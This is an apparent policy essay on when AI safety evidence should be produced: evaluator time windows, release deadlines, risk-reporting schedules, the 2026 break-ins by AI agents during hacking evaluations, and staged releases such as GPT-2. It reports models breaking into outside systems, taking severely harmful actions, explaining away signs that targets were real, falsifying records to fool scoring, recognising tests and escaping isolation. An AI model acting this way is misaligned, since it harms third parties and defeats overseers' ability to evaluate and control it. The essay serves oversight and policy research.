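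Some evidence suggests that approvals are withdrawn sooner when the confirmatory trial starts early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 withdrawn approvals for cancer treatments. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval, and 7.3 years if it hadn't. The sample is small and the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways, but a trial that starts sooner will generally finish sooner, when fewer patients and doctors rely on the drug.

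An AI regulator could borrow the idea by requiring a developer, before releasing a model, to begin its monitoring and state which results would lead it to withdraw the model. The developer would then have to choose its threshold before withdrawing the model could lose it customers.

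## Do release deadlines make safety evidence worse?

Overseers have good reason to want evidence before a launch, because it is easier to refuse a product than to recall it. But the launch date is also a deadline for the people producing that evidence. Evaluators who get a model five days before launch can report only what they find in that time.

### How long evaluators have

The evaluation window is the time an outside evaluator has with a model before the evaluator's report is due. The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says the same amount of time is often necessary for substantially novel systems. miclchen's AI-assisted list quotes both documents and collects the windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed. The table's last column shows those windows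 converted to weekdays.

| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed window | Business days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
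| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
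| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| EU Code's guideline | | | At least 20 |

None of these evaluations lasted 20 business days. GPT-5's came closest, as METR got access four weeks before the release. The list can't show what is typical, because many developers don't disclose how long evaluators had, and the earliest models in the table came out before the Code existed. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators generally get days rather than weeks, despite some recent improvement.

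Some earlier testing periods were much longer. Outside testers could try versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch. The AI Security Institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 and, less than three months later, three working days to test its successor.

Extra time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again. Even a few extra days can add a lot of testing time, because preparation takes up part of any window. If connecting the model to the tests and fixing bugs takes four days, a five-day window leaves one day for testing and a 20-day window leaves 16.

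A rushed capability test often underestimates a model's capabilities because the testers haven't had time to learn how to get its best performance. METR warned of this after testing o3. It had used only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and expected higher scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Haste can also make a model look more capable than it is, if nobody has time to check whether it earned a high score by cheating.

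Longer evaluation periods take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. The developer can avoid the delay by giving evaluators an unfinished version sooner, but then they test a slightly different model from the one it releases. METR got access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release.

The kind of access also matters. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. With all of that, an evaluator may learn more in a week than in a month with only the model's responses.

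### Why Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive people or secretly pursue their own goals. When it tested GPT-4.5 in early 2025, it could reuse tests it had run on an older model, o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that o1 schemed in all six of Apollo's tests, while GPT-4.5 did not scheme in three of them. Reusing tests is quick and makes the results easy to compare.

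A year later this no longer worked. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's early tests found no new examples of egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when it thought the situation was real. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo has also indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

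Apollo's decision was sensible, since a clean result from unsuitable tests could easily have given customers false reassurance. But Anthropic launched the model on schedule without the assessment. The EU's Code wouldn't necessarily have prevented that launch, since it calls only for outside reports that are available, and Apollo had no formal one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report that was also short

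Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that giving developers more time doesn't automatically improve safety evidence, although it should if deadlines make evidence worse.

Google released the model on March 25, 2025 as experimental, without a model card. A Google executive said the company had already tested the model's safety, including by trying to get around its protections, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on April 16, about three weeks later. It was only six pages long and contained little that outsiders could check.

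In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google and other developers had pledged there to assess the risks of their models and report on them publicly. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

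If Google had done the tests it described, the late card did not affect its decision to launch, because the company already had the results. But for three weeks, businesses had to decide without the card whether to use the model, researchers had no published results to challenge, and the lawmakers could not tell whether Google had kept its word. Google still controlled access to the model and could have withdrawn it if someone had found a serious problem in the card, but nobody outside the company could look for one there until the card was published.

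Rules that depend on a release also have a weakness, because a developer that can decide what counts as a release can decide when its report is due. People could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google called it "experimental", but Google treated the later, general release as the one that required a model card.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best statistical evidence on deadlines comes from medicine. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to complete its reviews by set dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then began to cluster in the last weeks before those dates.

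They also compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning. The withdrawal estimate was highly uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because very few drugs are ever withdrawn.

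FDA staff challenged the study in a letter to the journal and pointed to errors in its data. The researchers published a correction but stood by their conclusion. Their original figures are therefore best treated as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 study, as did Downing in 2017.

The deadline may not have caused all of these problems. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, so drugs still under review near the deadline will include more of the difficult cases. A fairer comparison is with drugs approved shortly after their deadlines, which were probably at least as difficult but got extra time. If those drugs turned out safer, that would be much better evidence that rushed reviews caused the problems.

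When FDA reviewers faced deadlines, the drug companies had already finished trials that took years, so the deadline limited only how long the agency could spend judging them. An AI model's launch date can limit both the testing and the time anyone has to consider the results. The AI Office may get its copy of the Model Report on the day of the launch, with no time to review it before release.

### The case for reporting by the calendar

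A developer could report on safety at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, instead of before each release. Supporters of this idea expect that any work that can block a launch will be finished on time, even if it is done badly. Companies are in a great hurry to release their models, and launches are already complicated. If a safety report is the last thing holding up a launch, safety researchers will have to drop more useful work to write it quickly.

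They also argue that a release-based rule leaves out models while they are used only inside the company. Staff may use a powerful model for months before customers get it, and some models never go on sale. If every requirement depends on a release, companies and governments may start to treat a model as harmless until then. Under California's SB 53, large developers must already submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but those are confidential.

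A calendar-based system would need extra rules. A developer might have to include in its reports any internal model that was much more capable than its public ones and that staff had used for longer than a set period. To protect its trade secrets, it could wait a few months before disclosing such a model. A milder version would still tie each report to a release but allow the report to follow within a month.

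Requiring a report before staff start using a model would provide evidence before more of the danger arises. However, it would move the rush to an earlier date, and companies would strongly resist describing models they hadn't announced. The start of internal use is also getting harder to identify, as companies train and use their models in more complicated ways.

Calendar deadlines can also cause rushed work. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days past the three-month interval set by its own policy. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Still, a quarterly deadline is probably less harmful than a launch date, because staff know about it well in advance and the company doesn't lose sales if the report is a few days late.

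The threat of lost sales also makes a launch deadline effective, because a company that can't sell a model until it finishes the report has a strong reason to finish it. With quarterly reporting, a company could publish a report on March 31 and release a far more dangerous model on April 1, and the public might not see an assessment of that model until the end of June.

### How old the evidence can get

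A periodic report uses results from an earlier model as evidence about later ones. That is reasonable if the later models are only slightly more capable and the safeguards have some margin. A simple calculation roughly estimates how much margin they need.

If a company reports every T months and each report describes the situation c months before publication, the public's information is T + c months old just before the next report appears. If capability doubles every d months, the newest model may by then be 2^((T + c)/d) times as capable as the one in the last report.

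METR's measurements of task length give a rough value for d. The measured length rose from about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 11 hours, on the lower count, for GPT-5.6 Sol about seven months later. That is roughly a fourfold increase, or a doubling every three and a half months.

| Reporting schedule | Greatest age of the evidence | Growth in task length by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
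| Every 6 months, with a 1-month lag | 7 months | About 4 times |
| Every 3 months, with a 1-month lag | 4 months | About 2.2 times |
| Every month, with no lag | 1 month | About 1.2 times |

With half-yearly reports, then, the safeguards described in a report should be strong enough for a model that can handle tasks about four times as long. This estimate is crude, because METR didn't consider its measurement of Sol robust, and a model that can do tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous. But the calculation does show that a safe reporting schedule can become unsafe if progress speeds up.

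It also assumes smooth progress, but progress sometimes jumps. The blogger thezvi (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was worth several ordinary releases. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR was still revising its review of part of Anthropic's February report after April 27. That review didn't apply to Mythos Preview, so readers had a careful outside opinion on a report that no longer covered Anthropic's most powerful model.

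A short check at release can catch such jumps. After its reassuring findings on GPT-5, METR mainly had to establish that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only a small improvement. It checked how long a task the model could complete and whether OpenAI had changed the design, the training incentives or what the model could do in the world in ways that mattered for risk. Whether a model is only a small improvement is a narrower question than whether it is safe, and evaluators are more likely to be able to answer it in two weeks.

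The check depends on tests that can still measure the difference between models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If every new model gets close to full marks, the scores can't distinguish a large improvement from a small one.

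### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has tried both approaches. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 2, the company checked before a release whether a model had crossed certain capability thresholds, which would require stronger safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

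Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, combines a calendar with two exceptions, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out.

| What happens | What Anthropic must publish | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time passes | A Risk Report on all its public models, and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports | Every 3 to 6 months |
| It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | At release |
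| It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than any it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days |

Anthropic still tests new models before release and publishes system cards for them. For Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, its *System Card* (2026) reports tests on biological and chemical weapons, automated research and misalignment. It concludes that the model didn't advance beyond the company's most capable one, which made a much longer analysis at release unnecessary.

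Both exceptions rely on Anthropic's judgement of what is "significantly" more capable or risky, and that judgement can depend on the test used. The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an internal model called Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capabilities index, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 would probably count as an ordinary improvement if judged only by the index, but might not if judged only by the second test.

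Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for programming, longer independent tasks and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. A rule that applied only to releases would therefore never have required Anthropic to tell the public about the model. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

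A periodic report can also reveal failures that aren't tied to any single launch. Anthropic disclosed in its regular reporting that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had introduced its strongest filters of this kind in May 2025, so the gap was probably still open when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and apparently wasn't disclosed at the first opportunity.

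### Who checks the reports, and when?

The August report appeared on August 14 and covered the situation up to July 15. Anthropic's policy allows a gap of up to 30 days, which thezvi thinks is now a long time in AI. Even overseers close to the company receive a Risk Report fairly late, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it first. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway.

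When there is a full outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Their criticism could therefore come more than five weeks after the board gets the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board's own review, and may later require this.

The policy requires an outside review only if two conditions hold: the report covers a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. It did not ask for one for the August report, but thezvi thinks it should next time.

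Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that the company is largely evaluating itself. They are also troubled that version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards. Anthropic could now conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptably high and still defend releasing the model, and they doubt that this would alarm people as much as a pause would. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

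Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause would let less careful competitors take the lead, and that the old rules gave its staff a strong reason to conclude that a model was below the threshold, because a test result could otherwise force the company to stop development. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably because they would rather have a company admit what it won't do than leave in place a promise it is likely to break.

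Release deadlines in general put pressure on the people who produce safety evidence. The more a result could hurt the company, the greater the pressure, particularly in the last week before a launch. Removing a result's consequences for the company should make it easier to report honestly, but then an alarming report may change nothing.

There is some evidence that the Risk Reports have been candid. thezvi, who was sceptical of them at first, now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. But if a model technically crosses a threshold and seems harmless, he expects a company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks it should be much harder to change the rules when a release is pending. Anthropic updated its policy four times between the end of February and early July 2026, and one update narrowed the threshold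 for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until it is about to apply or already does.

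## What if the danger begins before release?

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that the most powerful models can be dangerous before launch, which weakens the case for waiting until shortly before launch to test them. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys come before sale because the danger is mainly to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even while only its developer has it.

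### METR's case against relying on launch tests

METR worries that a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could copy the weights and use the model for attacks. Employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons without anyone outside the company knowing. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly as early as training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

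METR considers training harder to reverse than release. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and can stop staff from misusing it by cutting off their access. But thieves can steal the weights for as long as the company stores them, even if nobody is using the model.

METR doesn't want companies to drop their tests before release. It agrees that these can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for hacking, and calls them "likely a necessary measure", though an insufficient one. It argues that companies and governments have neglected other measures:

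- testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use
- forecasting what a model will be able to do, and not training one that the company's safeguards can't handle
- securing the weights before building more powerful models, and monitoring internal use
- publishing rules for deciding when to build larger models and when to disclose dangerous capabilities, with protection for whistleblowers

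When METR wrote this, it was mostly describing things that might happen.

### The break-ins of 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A rule that required tests only before release would never have applied to it.

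OpenAI had some warning. An internal service that its models had been misusing failed on July 4, and the company began a security response the next day. It started the evaluation on July 8, and by July 11 agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have understood the July 4 failure yet, but an overseer who heard about it on July 5 would have had three days to ask whether the evaluation should go ahead.

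OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on July 23, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three break-ins by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed.

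| Models | Entered outside systems | Developer found out | Public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 21 at the latest | July 21; detailed reports on August 26 |
| Three Claude models | April 2026 at the earliest | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | September 9 |

A transcript contained evidence of the January break-in before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but nobody at the company knew about it until about seven months later. Anthropic had already run the test and needed to read the results, so an earlier test would not have helped.

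Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. While the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. By September, other companies had also disclosed cybersecurity incidents. METR had counted 44 cases of agents from major developers misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but that figure includes agents that only faked results.

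The tests were dangerous partly because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure how well the models could hack without them. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents it reported.

The incidents strongly support METR's point about harmful behaviour before release, but they didn't involve theft of weights or misuse by employees. They also fell short of METR's worst case. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was to fool the automated scoring, not people.

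### Fast disclosure and a wrong first explanation

Anthropic told the public about its first three incidents a week after it began looking for them. At that point it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind. Further experiments suggested that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company said it had relied too much on the models' explanations because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It also admitted that its auditing before release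 had not detected misalignment this severe.

Publishing early was still right, because the affected organisations could begin repairs without knowing why a model had attacked them. Someone deciding whether to trust Mythos 5 with unsupervised work needed the later analysis, and the first one would have misled them.

Outside investigators helped check OpenAI's account. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the non-profit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Their work mostly covered July 7 to 13, so it can't settle what OpenAI should have done after the first warning. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue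 AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation that will initially last eight weeks.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working on research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each task before allowing it to resume. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the unreleased Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the later halt in September also came before any release of the models concerned.

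In November, OpenAI published its rule that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the safeguards differ by stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet count on a model to behave well. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow its actions. Some of these tests replay records of employees' past programming work. OpenAI also adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public version. Before release, it runs more safety tests and reviews the alarms the model set off during staff use. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

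OpenAI can also stop a model faster now. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A faster switch would have shortened only the last step in September, when OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a job. Under the standard OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause a job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If the September alert had that priority, OpenAI took far longer than the standard allows.

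The new rule's weak point is that OpenAI mostly judges itself at the first review, and outside tests come only at the second. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Outsiders could therefore see evidence earlier, but that wouldn't by itself let them stop staff from using a model.

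### What companies could disclose about internal models

Overseers can't scrutinize an internal model they don't know about. California and the EU require some reporting on internal use, but neither says exactly what the reports should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to specify this in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They focus on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can also use them.

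| Category | What to disclose, for example | Benefit | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their share of computing power | Outsiders can notice a jump in ability | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only broad figures |
| Usage | What the models do; how long they work without human direction | Outsiders can estimate how serious an accident might be | Rivals learn how the company works; its practices may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
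| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models and has tested that monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model could exploit the details | Redact the public version and transfer the full one securely |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses are forbidden; what happens after an alarm | Outsiders can judge the risk from insiders | Companies may avoid examining practices they would have to disclose | Keep some outside reviews confidential |

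There is evidence that sharing information about safeguards helps. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. An outsider with only a published summary could hardly have found them.

Some of the risks in the table affect only the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality won't stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, but that possibility is a reason for an overseer to ask for the information.

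If companies won't disclose everything, the researchers would have them start with which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how their internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they use, and how much of the new code and other changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. The last item matters because a misaligned model could insert flaws into its successor's training.

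An honest answer from OpenAI about its monitoring could have been useful before July 2026. The company said on August 18 that it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not monitored all other runs in which a model could use tools. The Hugging Face attack came out of an evaluation. However, Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does for the company, so a report could satisfy their proposal while leaving out a model that staff were only testing. Overseers should ask about those models too.

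Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. A large jump in capability would need a full report, but a company could mostly reaffirm its earlier argument if little had changed. Overseers would still have trouble checking these reports without access to the models. METR has since conducted a first assessment across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models.

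### Would checks before staff use do more harm than good?

Stricter checks slow research. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". Many Astra tasks were still on hold in mid-August, and the company moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Delaying that work can make models less safe.

But a check before staff use can be short. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before making it widely available to staff, according to Charnock and colleagues. A day adds little delay after months of training, but evaluators can't learn much in that time, especially about a model that works independently for longer than a day.

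A longer check would not find everything either. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only once staff used it. When OpenAI replayed some of those sessions with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions and missed only minor ones. If the company had needed complete evidence before letting anyone use the model, it might never have found the problem. A sensible rule would require a basic check before a few people use the model under close monitoring, and a more demanding one before everyone else does.

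Companies also worry about revealing unreleased products, but a check doesn't reveal anything by itself, and a company can report the result confidentially. METR accepts that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft. Still, OpenAI told the public about Astra's hacking ability the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, well before the model's release. That announcement is only weak evidence that companies will disclose less flattering results, since a warning about a model's power also advertises it.

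The most serious of these objections is that companies are in a hurry. Researchers want the best available model immediately, and rivals may already be using theirs. Internal models also change constantly, so a company might have to repeat the check every few weeks. Charnock and colleagues concede that having to report often could lead companies to rush their reports.

If its monitoring catches the problem, a company can correct a hasty decision about staff use more easily than one about release, because it can withdraw access without taking a product away from customers. But it can't reverse a theft or a break-in, so it should first finish the checks that guard against them, even if other tests have to wait.

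### Which "before" matters for each danger?

| Danger | When overseers need the evidence | What evidence can exist by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the weights | Before training produces a model worth stealing | Forecasts of the model's abilities; tests of the company's security |
| Break-ins during training or testing | Before the model can run code or use tools | Attempts to break the isolation; the behaviour of earlier models |
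| Misuse by staff | Before the first employees get access | Capability tests; rules on access and monitoring |
| Harmful behaviour during ordinary staff work | Before wide internal use | Alignment tests; a small, monitored trial |
| Misuse by customers and problems of mass use | Before release | Tests of the public safeguards; outside evaluations; experience from internal use |

A model's weights can be stolen before even an early test of the finished model. OpenAI strengthened its protection of Astra's weights after its tests showed how good the model might be at hacking, but the weights already existed by then. The company has to forecast a model's abilities before training, secure the weights as if the high end of the forecast were correct, and check during training whether the forecast was too low.

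Break-ins pose a different problem, because the test that would reveal a dangerous ability can itself cause the harm. Evaluators therefore need evidence about the test environment before they have much evidence about the model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own isolation, and they found new routes to the internet. A future model may be better at escaping than any of those attackers, so passing such a test doesn't prove that the isolation will hold, but it is much better evidence than a prompt that tells the model it has no internet access.

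## What does releasing a model in stages reveal?

A staged release lets the developer see how some customers use a model, which checks inside the company can't show, before deciding whether to release it more widely. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000 during the first week. With 5,000 users, it would harm about five people, which may be enough for the developer to notice and stop. With 100 million users, it would harm about 100,000 in that week.

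A stage also gives people time to prepare, for instance by repairing software that the model could help someone attack. They benefit from that time even if the developer has already set the date of the next stage. But the evidence from a stage protects later users only if the developer is willing to change the model or the release plan.

Developers use four main forms of staged release and often combine them.

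| Form | Examples | What the developer can learn | What it can't learn yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller versions first | GPT-2 | How people use a weaker model | What they will do with abilities that only the larger version has |
| Chosen users first | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 | How well the model does real work, and whether safeguards get in the way | What strangers and attackers will do |
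| Weaker functions first | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | Whether the filters hold, and how often they block harmless requests | What the public would do with the missing functions |
| Hosted access before open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | How a large public uses the model while the provider can still withdraw it | What people will do once they can remove the safeguards |

Stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) estimates that substantial research on how a system affects society takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The first stages of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each lasted less than two weeks.

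### GPT-2: four versions in nine months

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar topic, although it often needed a few tries and sometimes described fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its work, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

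It adopted the plan of releasing larger and larger versions only in May.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Fear of misuse; a wish to give researchers time to discuss publication |
| May | 355 million | Much less risk than the full model; many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | Readers found the text convincing, which made OpenAI more cautious |
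| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Only slightly more convincing than the previous version; no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with researchers. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had helped select the GPT-2 articles to imitate a disinformation campaign. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four extremist positions and got it to produce propaganda for them. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had been retrained.

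OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose, for example, that 1 in 1,000 articles is machine-written and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing. Among 100,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag nearly 5,000 written by people.

These studies were useful, but the researchers could have done most of them without any public release because they had private access to the larger models. The public stages produced less evidence. People built a website for trying the model and a tool for completing code, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable, so a few months without clear misuse of a weaker version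 gave little reassurance about a stronger one.

OpenAI's plan to release the full model went ahead by default, though a bad result could probably have delayed it. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the model in a few months, but that a partner's finding or misuse of the 774-million version could change this. It didn't say how bad the finding would have to be. In November it cited Cornell's newer survey, in which readers gave the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. It also said it was keeping to its original plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release, even though larger models had come out since August.

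OpenAI's use of the credibility scores has a weakness. In August, OpenAI became more cautious because people believed the text. By November, the text was slightly more believable, but OpenAI compared it with a version already public, so the extra risk looked small. A developer that judges each stage only against the previous one can, after enough small steps, release a model it would have refused to release all at once.

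Some AI researchers called the delay a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. The lack of visible misuse somewhat supports the view that OpenAI overstated the danger, although the full model wasn't public during those months. The delay may also have been too short, or too easy to get around, to matter. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

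But OpenAI reported in August that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and that two other teams had explicitly adopted a similar staged approach. So the delay probably kept the full model from people who couldn't train their own for at least six months. That was long enough to survey readers, but hardly long enough for the public to learn to distrust what it read online.

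### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

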